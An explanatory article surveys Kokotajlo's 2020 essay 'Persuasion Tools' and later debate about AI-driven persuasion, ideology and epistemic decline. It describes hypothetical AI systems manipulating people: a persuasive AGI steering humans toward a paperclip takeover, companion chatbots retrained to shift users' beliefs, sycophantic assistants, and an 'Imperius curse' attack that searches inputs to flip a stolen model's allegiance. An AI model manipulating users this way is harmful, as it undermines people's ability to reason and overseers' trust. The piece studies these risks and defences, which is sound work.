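# "Persuasion Tools": Daniel Kokotajlo's 2020 argument about AI, propaganda and ideology

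## What does the post claim, and how strongly?

Daniel Kokotajlo published the essay *Persuasion Tools* on 20 November 2020 on LessWrong, an online forum whose members discuss reasoning and the dangers of advanced AI. He claims that AI could make persuasion considerably more effective before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people. Societies might then get worse at forming true beliefs just when they have to decide what to do about AI.

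Kokotajlo had left a philosophy PhD to work on AI, and he wrote the essay as a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how advanced AI could cause suffering on a vast scale. He later forecast AI progress at OpenAI, then resigned. His *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* gives part of the reason, which is that he was losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He now leads the AI Futures Project, the small nonprofit that produced the scenario *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues.

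Kokotajlo posted the essay in November 2020, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could write passable prose on almost any subject, and two years before ChatGPT. He labelled it "speculation" in its first line, which is fair, since he ran no experiments and cited hardly any data. His list of things to read if he ever looked into the subject more deeply includes *Not Born Yesterday*, in which the psychologist Hugo Mercier argues that people are hard to fool.

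Kokotajlo never defines "persuasion tool", but his examples fit any technology that helps people change what they or others believe, value or do. A meme is an idea, belief or value that spreads from person to person and competes with others for adherents. He uses "ideology" broadly to mean a bundle of memes, whether political, religious or other, that retains adherents and attracts new ones. Collective epistemology is how well a society forms true beliefs and notices and solves its problems. Later writers tend to say "collective epistemics", and use "epistemic risk" for the danger that AI damages people's ability to reason well, individually or together.

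### A mild forecast with a long tail

The essay opens with three alarming remarks by other LessWrong writers. Wei Dai imagines a system that takes any conclusion and any target audience and returns the most convincing arguments for it, so that nobody can join a discussion without putting their own values at risk. Benquo wonders whether most people already live in such a world, and so ignore clever arguments and look for signs that the speaker is on their side. The third remark, from Wei Dai's list of unusual AI disasters, describes AI-powered "memetic warfare" that leaves all humans effectively insane.

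Kokotajlo does not expect this, however. He thinks persuasion tools will probably improve slowly and gradually, and that defences against them will improve too. He forecasts a deterioration of collective epistemology, "but not a massive one". He writes about the subject anyway for two reasons. He has not ruled out the extreme versions, especially in a "slow takeoff", where AI goes from modest to overwhelming ability over years and unsettles the world in the process. He also thinks even a small decline would do real damage.

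The body of the essay makes stronger claims than its opening. Kokotajlo writes there that the balance between tools and defences "may shift heavily" towards the tools before other kinds of transformative AI arrive, and he calls "a rapid transition to a world with fewer, more powerful ideologies" the likely result. Some of the difference arises because the rapid transition comes in a part of the essay about the effects of *powerful* tools, which assumes that they arrive. But a heavy shift in the balance and an overall shift that "isn't huge" cannot both be his central expectation. The most charitable reading is probably that he expects a mild decline, gives some weight to a much worse one, and spends most of the essay on the worse one because it is more interesting. Near the end he returns to the milder view and doubts that the tools will improve either suddenly or massively.

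The only number Kokotajlo attaches to his overall view is a 5% credence (his subjective probability) that this topic is "the new Cause X, more important than (traditional) AI alignment even", and he adds at once that it probably isn't. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people actually want, and "Cause X" is slang among effective altruists for a hugely important problem that they have so far overlooked. The 5% concerns how the topic should rank against alignment, which he already thought extremely important. It is separate from his probability of a catastrophe and from his probability that persuasion tools will damage society, which he thinks likely to some degree. He says that anyone who cares less about alignment, or expects AI to take longer, ought to be keener on studying persuasion tools than he is.

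Accordingly, he offers little practical advice. He doubts that anyone in his circle can do much to prevent the decline, and he notes that many people already warn about filter bubbles and recommendation algorithms. He wants someone to find out how likely the decline is and when it would come, because anyone whose AI policy strategy relies on sensible public debate needs to know whether to expect it.

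The essay contains no dates. A year later, when a reviewer tried to spell out what it implied for the next two years, Kokotajlo objected that this was far too soon and that he was thinking of something more like five. He was also unsure that chatbots would ever matter much for persuasion. He thought the best tools at that time were of other kinds, and that this might always be true.

### Why a small decline would matter

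The argument rests on an earlier post, *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, in which Kokotajlo argued that people who want to reduce AI risk should plan around the point of no return rather than the day an AI seizes power. After the point of no return, which may come years earlier, they can no longer reduce the risk much. In one of his three examples, a superhuman AI is still safely contained, but nobody knows how to align it and rivals are about to release their own. In another, fairly weak AI systems earn so much money that political opposition makes slowing down impossible.

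In the remaining example, persuasion tools, AI is not yet good at much except persuasion, but public life has become so tribal that no government or AI company will listen to a warning about AI. Ideological factions with more money and data, and therefore better tools, hold everyone's attention. Or perhaps the people who would have given the warning have fallen out with each other, or can no longer tell what is true.

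Kokotajlo argues that persuasion tools weaken a society's ability to notice and solve problems, including those of AI safety and governance. The people working on AI safety and governance therefore lose influence sooner than they otherwise would, and the point of no return moves closer, even if AI advances no faster. This is what he means when he writes that such declines "basically shorten timelines". He also calls the decline an existential risk factor, meaning something that makes human extinction or permanent collapse more likely without itself causing it, and he lists a third world war, revolutions and terrorism among the other things it could make more likely.

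None of this requires a large effect on any one person. Kokotajlo thinks a decline limited to the community that works on AI risk, or to the people it hopes to influence, would be almost as bad as one across the whole of society.

One critic of the earlier post objected to the idea of a point of no return. The moment when it becomes too late to stop a falling ball from hitting the ground depends on how strong a net you have. The critic argued that "too late" therefore describes somebody's means of acting rather than an event in the world, and that influence probably declines gradually, with no single moment at which all is lost. Kokotajlo agreed that the point depends on who is acting, and replied that he had always meant it relative to a "we" with some present amount of influence. The criticism does little harm to the persuasion argument, which needs only that influence shrinks as public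 reasoning gets worse. Kokotajlo had also allowed that the loss might be gradual and might have begun years ago. But the lack of a date makes the claim harder to check, because nobody can measure how many years sooner the point will arrive because of persuasion tools.

### Six kinds of tool

Kokotajlo lists six kinds of persuasion tool and says that most of them already existed in 2020 "in weak form".

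Analyzers are the most ordinary of the tools. By 2020, campaigns and advertisers routinely used them to study voters and customers, by running focus groups, examining demographic data, and showing two versions of a message to different groups to see which worked better. Kokotajlo asks the reader to imagine the same analysis steadily improving and guiding the production of many more kinds of content than adverts.

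Feeders are the recommendation algorithms that platforms use to choose what their users see, and they were also everywhere in 2020. Kokotajlo includes search engines because they partly control what people find even when they go looking for themselves. He suspects that selective reporting does more harm than fake news. A commenter added that someone who researches a question alone, using results a company has picked to push them one way, ends up with the company's conclusion and believes it is their own.

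Kokotajlo based his idea of a persuasive chatbot on XiaoIce, a companion chatbot that Microsoft had built for the Chinese market. He imagined a company that first tunes such a system to keep millions of daily users engaged, then retrains it to convince them, for example, that a conspiracy theory is false or that a certain government is good. The order matters because users would already be fond of the chatbot when the persuasion starts. This was mostly a prospect in 2020, when he expected "halfway-decent" chatbots at some point before AGI.

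A coach suggests what a user should say to persuade someone, but never speaks to that person itself. The user gives it the history of their conversations with the target and anything else they know about them. Kokotajlo had no real example when he wrote the post. On 21 May 2021 he added one, a vaccine-persuasion tool from *The New York Times*, and called it a worrying precedent. The newspaper had run it the day before under the headline "Your Friend Doesn't Want the Vaccine. What Do You Say?", according to KFF Health News' *Viewpoints*, which credits the piece to Arnaud Gagneur and Karin Tamerius.

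The example fits less well than he suggests. *How to talk to people with vaccine hesitancy*, from the National Center for Science Education, an American group that supports science teachers, recommended the tool to teachers and explained how it worked. Users chose replies to a hypothetical friend and learned which ones were likely to succeed. The tool was a practice exercise that used no information about the real friend, whereas the coach Kokotajlo describes gets its power from the target's own data. Still, it is an example of a respected institution giving the public a tool for persuading their friends, in a cause it thought good, which may be the precedent that worried him.

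The essay then moves from software to drugs. Kokotajlo mentions rumours that scopolamine makes people suggestible. He allows that they may be false, but supposes that someone could invent a drug that has this effect at least to some extent. The user would slip a dose too mild to notice into a target's drink at dinner, then make a request that a coach had prepared. No such drug had been shown to exist, and the only support in the comments was a story about a friend who had taken LSD.

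The "Imperius curse", named after the Harry Potter spell that puts its victim under the caster's command, targets other AI systems. It is a kind of adversarial example, an input designed to make a machine-learning system go wrong. An attacker steals a copy of an AI, tries enormous numbers of inputs on it, and keeps the sequence most likely to make it grant a request, adopt a belief or change sides in a conflict. Kokotajlo presumes that the method would not work on humans, because no one can copy a person and test inputs on the copy. Researchers had long known how to fool image classifiers this way, but in 2020 no AI system had allegiances for an attacker to change. Kokotajlo does not return to this kind of tool in his argument about society.

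### Does a tool without goals "take over"?

The essay's subtitle is "AI takeover without AGI or agency?" An AI with agency plans and acts to pursue its own goals, rather than serving as a tool that people direct. A second copy of the text, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk as *Persuasion Tools*, has "without takeoff or agency" instead. In both versions, "takeover" is an odd word for what the essay describes. *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) defines a takeover as a situation where AI systems with undesirable goals make the most consequential decisions about the future. Persuasion tools have no goals, and in Kokotajlo's account people still make the decisions.

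A commenter who otherwise liked the essay objected that Kokotajlo had described a risk factor, or a way for some humans to gain power over others, and asked why an AI without goals would want to take over anything. Kokotajlo conceded that the wording "was a mistake in retrospect". He no longer remembered why he had chosen it, but guessed that he had been alluding to the earlier post, which treats takeover as one special case of the point of no return.

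Kokotajlo did not give the idea up entirely, however, and defended it with two stories. In the first, a very persuasive AGI talks people into conquering the world to make as many paperclips as possible. Humans do the fighting and the research, so it looks like one group of people defeating the rest, but the AGI plans the strategy and the humans do its bidding. Kokotajlo thinks it is fair to call this an AI takeover. In the second story, there is no AGI, only a persuasion tool. As a joke, some people set it to persuade people to maximise paperclips and try it on themselves, and it works. They keep using and improving the tool so that their commitment never fades, and their growing faction conquers the world. This time humans do the planning too, but Kokotajlo says an AI has still made them reshape the world according to inhuman values.

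He admits that the second story is wildly unrealistic and offers a sober version. He thinks people probably will use persuasion tools on themselves to strengthen the beliefs they already hold. He calls the worldview they feed into the tool the payload. Even a shift of a few percentage points, on a measure such as agreement from 0 to 100, would matter to society, he thinks. Since nobody's worldview is entirely true and good, everyone who does this will entrench some error. He calls this a "non-central case" of AI takeover, though he does not much care about the terminology.

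This does not justify the word "takeover". In the first story the AGI picks the goal and would find another way to reach it if the humans wavered, whereas in the second the humans pick the goal and the tool only stops them from going back on it. People have always had ways of binding themselves like this, from oaths to monasteries, and we do not call those takeovers. The sober version is even less like a takeover, because the payload is something its users already believed, so the values are not inhuman. Kokotajlo's own feeders would have given him a better case, because if a company trains a feed purely to hold attention and it gradually makes its users more extreme, nobody chose the views they end up with.

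The stories work better as an account of how people could lose control without any AI having that goal. Once the paperclip faction has used its tool, nobody can reconsider, including the people who started it as a joke, and the damage comes from losing that ability. Kokotajlo emphasizes the falsehoods the tool spreads, but everyone already holds some false beliefs, and we mostly survive because we can change our minds.

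This is close to what later writers call lock-in, a state in which particular values or beliefs are so entrenched that they can hardly be changed. The essay does not use the term. The commenter who disliked the subtitle brought up "value lock-in" as a more speculative extreme. Kokotajlo made the weaker claim that ideologies would become stronger, "harder to eradicate from hosts" and better at spreading. An ideology can be much harder to shift than its predecessors and still collapse within a generation.

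## Why would persuasion tools come before AGI, and why would they strengthen ideologies?

Kokotajlo gives his reasons as a loose list, with a few sentences on each. Put in order, they make an argument with five premises:

1. Persuading people does not take general intelligence, so persuasion tools can become much better before anyone builds AGI.
2. Progress in AI will make them better, because developers will be able to measure people's views cheaply, learn quickly from what works, and find techniques that no human has had time to perfect.
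3. Defences will improve more slowly than the tools.
4. Ideologies will use the tools, both to keep their own members and to win over outsiders.
5. Access will be unequal, and larger ideologies will have the advantage because they have more money and data.

If powerful tools do arrive, he concludes, the likely result is a rapid move to fewer and stronger ideologies.

### Why the tools could improve early

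Kokotajlo says that persuasion is not "AGI-complete", meaning that it doesn't require AGI. This is hard to dispute, since advertisers already change some minds with software that understands nothing. He also points out that a chatbot not smart enough to be good company might still be good at coaching a human persuader, by predicting how the target will react.

A LessWrong commenter has since given a reason to expect AI to master persuasion late. Persuasive people probably had more surviving children, so evolution has had a long time to optimise the human brain for persuasion and hardly any to optimise it for mathematics. AI might therefore overtake us in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, long before it overtakes us in persuasion. The commenter was not confident of this. Even if it is right, it only concerns tools that beat the best human persuaders, and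 Kokotajlo's argument doesn't require tools that good. A mediocre persuader could change a society if it cost almost nothing and could talk to a million people at once.

Kokotajlo expects language models to improve persuasion tools partly by making opinions easier to measure. A company can easily count clicks and purchases, but it used to have to ask users about their politics. A language model can estimate users' ideology from what they write. Developers can then use those estimates to train a system to shift users' ideology, just as they train a feed to increase viewing time.

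Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, doubted that many companies would do this. He and Kokotajlo argued about it around 2022 in the comments on Karnofsky's *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, a post defending a method of forecasting when transformative AI will arrive. Karnofsky expected most media to keep optimising for engagement, the time and attention users give them, because it is far easier to measure than persuasion and pays for itself. Anyone who targets persuasion needs a subsidy to compete. There are also norms against targeting persuasion.

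Kokotajlo answered that censorship puts platforms at a disadvantage too, so platforms that simply maximise engagement ought to have driven out the ones that censor, yet he saw censorship spreading. He said that as far as he knew no platform was measuring its users' opinions and training on them, but he did not think it much of a stretch. The comparison with censorship is loose, because governments, advertisers and users press platforms to remove posts, and there is less pressure on platforms to change anyone's politics. But somebody will pay for persuasion tools, since the 2020 elections in the United States cost more than $14 billion, much of it spent on trying to win votes. It is much less certain that the tools will spread from campaigns and state propaganda to nearly every website, as Karnofsky took Kokotajlo to expect.

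One objection is that people learn to see through propaganda. Kokotajlo agrees that they have in the past, but he argues that fast feedback could change this. A ministry that printed posters found out late, if at all, whether they worked, while a modern tool can learn constantly from the whole population. It might therefore find new methods faster than people learn to see through the old ones.

He also guesses that persuasion has a lot of room to improve. He compares persuasion strategies to engines, because a complicated design may work very well, but only after someone has refined it for a particular use. No human can refine a strategy by having the same conversation a million times. Kokotajlo imagines a tool that has data on many similar people and has learned to raise the simulation argument, the idea that we may be living inside a computer simulation. When the target rejects it, the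 tool challenges them to justify their prejudice against machine consciousness, and in 90% of cases they get flustered. The tool then expresses sympathy and changes the subject. A week later, half of them go along with an argument for machine rights, compared with 10% normally.

Kokotajlo made up these figures to illustrate what a tool might discover. Nobody knew whether such sequences existed. If they do, a system that learned from millions of conversations would have a good chance of finding them. But people may differ too much, even within one demographic group, for a sequence with that many steps to work reliably.

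Karnofsky guessed that the returns to improving persuasion diminish quickly. Most people start out incompetent at persuasion because they imagine that their audience is like themselves. Learning how the audience differs helps a lot, but after that, he thought, more focus groups and testing add only moderately. He also doubted that anyone could produce deep conversions on demand. Much of today's persuasion either works by immersion, as when someone grows up in a community committed to certain views, or gets people who hardly care to do something easy, like voting or posting. The second kind can eventually shift identities and coalitions, but it is still far from immersion.

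Kokotajlo replied, "These are all good points," and did not try to rebut them. He said this was exactly the sort of thing he wished people would research. He could have answered that gains may level off for focus groups but resume with a different kind of tool, such as a chatbot that can talk back. A companion that someone confides in every day for years might even count as immersion. That would still be a guess, though, as is the claim that persuasion tools have room to improve.

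The "overhang" is the weakest of the reasons. Kokotajlo suggests that some methods of persuasion are undeveloped because they are expensive and immoral and might not work. His example is drugs, which he says hardly anyone has tried to develop for persuasion, apart from a few cases like MKULTRA, the CIA's mind-control experiments in the 1950s and 1960s. As technology lowers the cost, someone will eventually try, and will progress fast because the other technology they need already exists. Success would then attract more and richer imitators. He thinks the same might be true of persuasion tools in general.

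But MKULTRA's researchers had years of funding and few scruples, and they never found a reliable way to control anyone, which suggests that there may have been none to find. When Karnofsky asked for cases in which drugs had systematically caused lasting changes in people's views without immersion in a new social setting, Kokotajlo offered none. An overhang would also make progress sudden once it began, but elsewhere in the essay Kokotajlo doubts that persuasion tools will improve suddenly.

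### Printing and radio

Kokotajlo argues from history that the balance between opposing technologies shifts all the time, as it has between weapons and armour. The printing press, radio and the internet each arguably shifted the balance towards persuasion in turn. He reports that "some have suggested" that printing helped cause Europe's religious wars and that radio helped the totalitarian movements of the early twentieth century.

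A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Kokotajlo also posted the essay, took a more optimistic view of the same history, in which a few powerful groups control a new medium at first, but other people then gain access and the debate slowly moves towards the truth. Kokotajlo replied with more examples of harm, including radio's role in the genocide in Darfur (he probably meant Rwanda, where broadcasters incited the killings of 1994). But he conceded that the good effects of these media might have outweighed the bad, and wrote that he had "no idea really".

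Neither man mentioned that printing and radio had opposite effects on the number of ideologies. Before printing, one church dominated western Europe. Within a century of Luther, it had several large rivals and many small ones, all of them with presses. Radio helped single parties dominate whole countries, largely because the state could control the transmitters. The effects of printing were also slow, since Gutenberg finished his Bible in the 1450s and the Thirty Years' War began in 1618. The precedents are therefore good evidence that a new medium can unsettle a society, but not that the next one will quickly reduce the number of ideologies.

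Karnofsky argued that this kind of reasoning, if sound, would have led people to expect a point of no return from radio, television and the internet. He asked why, if changes in persuasion are so dangerous, the focus should be on AI, and which developments had looked most likely, in advance, to transform how ideas spread. Kokotajlo called this a "good argument" and tentatively ranked the internet and big data first, language models used for propaganda and censorship second, radio and television third, and the changing business models of the media last. He added that most of the improvement in propaganda and censorship would come from things other than AI.

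This is a large concession for an essay about AI, but Kokotajlo replied that he had never claimed anything unprecedented was coming. He argued that public reasoning has become extremely bad before, as it did under totalitarian regimes, so it could again, and an argument that this is about to happen deserves investigation. However, some of those societies recovered, so to show that there would be a point of no return, he has to explain why the next one would not. His reason is that a country that reasons badly while companies are building AGI may not get the chance to recover.

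Karnofsky and Kokotajlo also disagreed about whether anyone can forecast such effects. Karnofsky imagined a chart of how easy it has been, since the dawn of civilisation, to get the important parts of society to recognise and deal with a tricky new problem. He expected the line to jump around, and thought it very hard to predict how any one technology would move it. Kokotajlo agreed that it would jump around, but didn't think we should give up on forecasting it, since "we haven't even tried". He argued that propaganda and censorship were getting cheaper and more effective, and he saw nothing rising to counter them. He also said he had no good metrics to forecast with.

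### How a small advantage compounds

Kokotajlo compares memes to species in an ecosystem. Some live only in a particular niche, some are spreading, some are dying out, and many are in equilibrium until the climate changes. In this analogy, persuasion tools change the climate. He thinks the larger ideologies will probably gain the most, and adds that the tools improve with use. He allows that the balance of power among ideologies might stay the same if they all got equally good tools.

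Kokotajlo says that a tool which helps your memes replicate 10% faster is "a big deal", but does not work out why. If two ideologies start with the same number of followers, and one multiplies its following by 10% more than the other in every round of spreading, then after *n* rounds it will have 1.1 to the power *n* times as many followers. The table compares this with less favourable assumptions.

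| Assumption | Ratio after 10 rounds | Ratio after 25 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One side multiplies 10% faster in every round | 2.6 to 1 | 10.8 to 1 |
| Both sides have the tool | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| The 10% advantage shrinks by a tenth each round | 1.9 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| Members stay, and one side adds 5.5% new recruits a round while the other adds 5% | 1.05 to 1 | 1.13 to 1 |

In the last row, one side is still 10% better at recruiting, but most of its followers in any round are people it already had, so the improvement has little effect. Large religions and political parties are closer to this than to a slogan that spreads afresh every day. The length of a round also matters. If a round is the time a post takes to spread, 25 rounds might pass in a month, but if children mostly learn an ideology from their parents, a round is a generation and 25 rounds take about six centuries.

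Saturation also shrinks the gap. If two ideologies appeal to separate audiences of the same size, the faster one wins over its whole audience first, but the slower one catches up and they end up equal. Niches have this effect in Kokotajlo's analogy. One ideology can drive out another only if they compete for the same people.

So the conclusion depends on the advantage lasting. Kokotajlo has reason to expect that it will, because success brings money and data, which lead to better tools. If so, the advantage would grow, and the first row of the table would be an underestimate. But if Karnofsky is right that returns diminish quickly, a rich movement gains little from spending millions more, and a poorer one soon has a tool nearly as good. Companies may also sell the same tool to everyone.

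Data is harder to share, and Kokotajlo expects communities to hoard it. A movement could use its chat logs and email threads to keep its members loyal, but a rival could steal them and use them to attack the movement. He also thinks that central control of the tools would standardise members' beliefs and reduce splits. But if the tools are cheap, dissidents can use them to start a breakaway movement, much as Protestants used the printing press.

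It is fairly safe to assume that ideologies will use whatever persuasion tools work, and that some will get them before others. Kokotajlo guesses that the early adopters will stay ahead. His argument is probably stronger for states, which can use force to deny the tools to their opponents. He expects authoritarian propaganda to improve and suggests that democracies might be at a major disadvantage, partly because techniques for dividing a population would improve at the same time.

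### Is it about AI at all?

One LessWrong commenter argued that we should worry about how good we are at persuasion relative to the other skills that shape the future, not about better persuasion in itself. The commenter called values "attractive" if they have a structural advantage, either because it is easier to persuade people of them or because they tend to win out over others. Which values are attractive depends on the technology of the time. Better persuasion would change which values are attractive, but so would anything else that changes how people deliberate. If better persuasion were worrying in itself, the commenter argued, we ought to worry about education too, since it makes people better at arguing.

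Kokotajlo replied that he fully agreed that his subject was memes and ideologies. He was not worried about education, which did not seem to have made people much more rational as a group, and he suspected that the internet had larger effects.

They disagreed more about how fast memes adapt. The commenter expected the most attractive values after a change in technology to resemble the most attractive ones before it, so they would already be common and nothing very strange would take over. Kokotajlo was not sure that memes adapt so fast. They adapt much faster than species, which take thousands of years or more, but technology is accelerating, and at some point the environment may change faster than well-adapted memes can appear and spread. He said he knew little of the mathematics behind this. He also doubted that attractive values would be good ones, even in equilibrium. He had somewhat more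 hope for beliefs, because reality can correct them, though he thought plenty of false beliefs seem attractive.

Most of Kokotajlo's argument is compatible with this objection. If the objection is right, AI is one cause among several, which he also conceded to Karnofsky. The commenter agreed that AI might bring an unusually sharp change, and therefore called for unusual caution. The commenter also raised a concern missing from the essay, that a change in values can be permanent without anyone enforcing it, because people who hold the new values don't want to go back.

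### Fewer ideologies, or stickier ones?

The commenter who objected to the subtitle was Sam Clarke, one of the two researchers who wrote the paper on takeover scenarios mentioned earlier. His other criticism, also in *All of Sam Clarke's Comments + Replies*, changes the argument more. He thought persuasion tools could do harm even if the number of ideologies stayed about the same, because each could become more "sticky", meaning that fewer people would leave it. People would then have less reasonable debate and fewer sources trusted on several sides, and they would find it harder to coordinate. He compared this to the COVID-19 pandemic, when some people refused vaccines and masks partly because they did not trust public health advice.

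Kokotajlo rightly accepted this, writing that "perhaps I was wrong to emphasize the change in number of ideologies". Ideologies can become stickier without any of them winning, so this effect does not depend on unequal access or a lasting lead. In the illustration, giving both sides the tool removes the gap between them, but if they use it to keep their own members, both become harder to leave. Keeping members is also an easier task for the tool than converting people. Karnofsky doubted that today's persuaders can convert people deeply, but members of a committed community have already been immersed in it, so the tool only has to help keep them there. Stickier ideologies are also enough to cause what Kokotajlo fears, which is that people will not listen to warnings about AI.

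### What would a defence look like?

Kokotajlo says several times that defences against persuasion tools will improve, but he doesn't say what they are. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, asked him what they were. Wei Dai, whom Kokotajlo quotes at the top of the essay, could think of only two that would work in the long run. One is to solve "metaphilosophy", which means working out what makes reasoning about philosophical and moral questions reliable. AI systems could then tell correct arguments from merely persuasive ones and filter out the latter for us. The other is to retreat into a bubble of trusted people and AIs and block everything from outside.

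Kokotajlo mostly agreed about the long run. For the short run he suggested debate, a proposed technique in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. He also mentioned Wikipedia and the publicly searchable record that internet conversations leave. He thought the balance was moving the wrong way but hoped it might move back. Years later, Wei Dai was still discussing metaphilosophy and AI "superpersuasion" in *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

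Wei Dai debated this in more detail with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in another LessWrong thread. Christiano imagined automated systems that read each message before he does and tell him what effect its sender intends. He argued that if an attacker's AI can work out that a message will probably make him do something for reasons he would not endorse, an equally capable AI on his side can work that out too. Senders would also have to leave a deposit or accept legal liability, so that failed attacks cost them something. He compared the problem to computer security, and thought it was not especially hard in principle but might be too hard for our civilisation.

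In reply, Wei Dai described an attack that looks like an ordinary conversation about right and wrong, but in which an AI chooses each remark to lead the listener to a particular conclusion. The argument may contain a philosophical mistake that neither the listener nor the listener's AI can detect. A filter could flag anything the speaker would not naturally say, but it would also flag people who had honestly changed their minds, and they might keep quiet for fear of being blocked. Christiano thought a good defender would eventually notice that the errors all pushed the same way. He also hoped people would put off most of their moral deliberation until the dangerous period was over.

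Christiano's filter protects only people who have an AI as capable as the attacker's and can trust its supplier. When Kokotajlo wrote, campaigns and advertisers were already paying for persuasion tools, while most people had little protection beyond a spam filter. This gap is probably the best reason to expect defences to lag, though Kokotajlo does not give it.

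## Who took up the argument, and what did they change?

Kokotajlo wanted someone to find out how likely the decline was and when it would come. Several writers have since treated the problem at greater length, but only some cite his essay, mostly as background reading. They say less than he did about a point of no return and more about what ordinary users will want from their AI systems.

Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) came out thirteen months after Kokotajlo's essay. Barnes later founded METR, which tests what AI models can do. She credits most of the ideas in the essay to Carl Shulman, who studies the consequences of advanced AI, and links to one earlier piece on the subject without naming its author. Her essay overlaps a good deal with Kokotajlo's, but that does not prove that hers grew out of his.

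### How good would the tools have to be?

Kokotajlo never said how well a tool would have to work before it became dangerous. Barnes describes three systems that she would count as persuasive.

The most powerful AI Barnes describes talks to people through a simulated human face. They know that it is an AI, that it can fake realistic video and that it may be lying, and they can leave whenever they like. Barnes calls its persuasion "highly competent" if there is an even chance that they come away trusting it more than any other source and keep trusting it that much for the next few days. She points out that the effect doesn't need to be permanent, as long as people come back before it wears off.

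She would call the other two "moderately competent". One is a companion with a personality tailored to its user, who has an even chance of becoming attached to it within some months. Whoever controls the companion chooses its opinions, which influence the user about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner's would. The other is an assistant that gives correct answers about everyday matters, where users can check them. Because of this, there is an even chance that a user will also trust it over their friends on questions they can't check, and let it summarise the news.

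Barnes mainly adds a reason why such systems could arrive before AI that can plan. Kokotajlo had said only that persuasion doesn't require AGI, whereas Barnes looks at how developers would train the system. A persuasive conversation takes minutes or hours, and developers can ask the other person afterwards what they think. She calculates that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour. The system could also start by imitating people who are good at persuasion. Training an AI to act in the world over days or years is much harder.

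She admits that this feedback is imperfect, since what people say right after a conversation may not reflect what they believe or affect what they do later. Developers would need follow-up surveys or records of people's behavior over time, which are slower to collect.

Barnes then estimates how likely each system is to be technically possible at least a year before AI can make long-term strategic plans, given roughly $100 million of dedicated effort. She gives 15% for the highly competent persuader and 30% each for the companion and the assistant, and calls these "very made-up numbers". These low estimates seem to weaken Kokotajlo's argument, which needs persuasion tools to arrive before AI can plan this way, but his argument doesn't require tools as capable as the ones she describes. A recommendation algorithm that nudged millions of people slightly would fail all three of her tests and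 could still have the effects he fears.

### Exotic tools or ordinary propaganda?

Barnes also doubts that persuasion works very well today. She reports that political canvassing in the United States seems to have little effect, and that only about 5% of Americans switched their leaning between the two main parties from 2011 to 2017. She found some studies in which propaganda or misinformation moved vote shares by one or two percentage points, though usually after little exposure, such as a few minutes of television a week. She also argues that people whom strangers could easily manipulate would have done badly in the ancestral environment, so we shouldn't expect many easy tricks. She thinks most past worries about epistemic decline were mistaken, so she asks for stronger evidence than usual.

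She answers these doubts by arguing that human persuaders have been short of time. Nobody could give every voter a charming human friend for a year, but a company could give every voter an AI. This is why AI companions and assistants matter so much to her argument.

In a comment, Kokotajlo agreed with most of the essay but thought she emphasised exotic possibilities and neglected mundane ones. Even the assistant she described was more extreme than anything he expected within five years. He described a world with no exciting chatbots in which, by 2026, AI had made censorship a hundred times cheaper and propaganda twice as effective. He said he would still consider that world really dangerous. As in "Persuasion Tools", he expected the ideologies with the latest tools to spread and become more dogmatic.

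Barnes's evidence weakens the propaganda half of this argument. If a campaign shifts one or two points of the vote, one that works twice as well shifts two to four, which can decide an election but is far from capturing a population. The censorship half holds up better, because censors only have to keep people from hearing the other side, not change their minds, and using AI to read everything is much cheaper than paying people to do it. States already use a lot of labour for this kind of work. Barnes cites an estimate that people paid by the Chinese Communist Party write about 500 million social media posts, and she thinks language models could easily do this work instead.

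She also warns that, even without a propagandist, a company that trains its AI on customer feedback alone will tend to get a system that tells people what they want to hear and confirms what they already believe. Barnes had imagined companies using companion bots to turn the public against regulation, so Kokotajlo asked GPT-3 five times what it thought of such regulation. Two answers were in favour, two were against and one was confused. He suspected that companies would not need to tell their chatbots to argue on their own behalf, because users would reward the ones that did. Five answers from one model are very little evidence, but the mechanism is plausible, and it fits his worry about AI changing people's values better than stories about paperclip-maximising AI do.

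Overall, Barnes guesses that the threat is about ten times smaller than ordinary alignment failure. She adds that the two overlap, and that it would be just as reasonable to say that a quarter of the disasters resembling alignment failure will involve society-wide persuasion. Kokotajlo's 5% credence that the topic matters more than alignment is compatible with her estimate, though it sounds more alarming. Someone can think one threat is probably a tenth the size of another and still allow a 5% chance that it is larger.

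### Splintering instead of merging

*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) cites Kokotajlo's essay twice. Sam Clarke also criticised the essay on LessWrong. The survey first cites it in a discussion of power, for the claim that better language models could lead to tools that persuade people effectively. It presents these tools, just after facial recognition, as another way for companies and governments to gain control over individuals. It cites the essay again in a discussion of how societies form beliefs and solve problems, this time about tools that tailor their messages to each user.

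Both times, Clarke and Whittlestone use the essay only to show that such tools are possible. They leave out the point of no return and Kokotajlo's reasons for expecting the tools before AGI. This seems right, since Kokotajlo labelled the essay speculation and it can't support much more.

Kokotajlo expected a world with fewer ideologies, but Clarke and Whittlestone describe almost the reverse. They suggest that if many groups used the tools to promote many different ideas, the world could splinter into isolated "epistemic communities" with little dialogue between them, even without deliberate misuse. Personalised feeds could have the same effect. As people became aware of all this, they might find it harder to judge whether any source was trustworthy, and trust would fall generally. The survey's example is the reluctance to accept vaccines and masks during the COVID-19 pandemic, which Clarke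 also used on LessWrong.

They also offer the *New York Times* vaccine tool, which worried Kokotajlo, as an example of persuasion tools doing social good.

Barnes had imagined isolated communities too, and explained how fear might create them. If people know that a rival's AI could manipulate them, they have a reason to keep themselves and their children away from anything that doesn't match their ideology. Kokotajlo expected defences to limit the damage from persuasion tools, but this kind of defence would cause that damage by isolating people.

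### Tools that favour the truth

In two 2024 Forethought pieces, *Project ideas* and *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, Lukas Finnveden lists Kokotajlo's and Barnes's essays together as earlier work. He too thanks Shulman for many of the ideas, so Shulman may have influenced this line of work more than Kokotajlo did.

Finnveden turns the worry into a programme of work. He expects AI to change how people find things out whatever anyone does, and asks how to make that change a good one. One of his goals involves what he calls asymmetric persuasion, a comparison of how well an AI can persuade people of true things with how well it can persuade them of anything.

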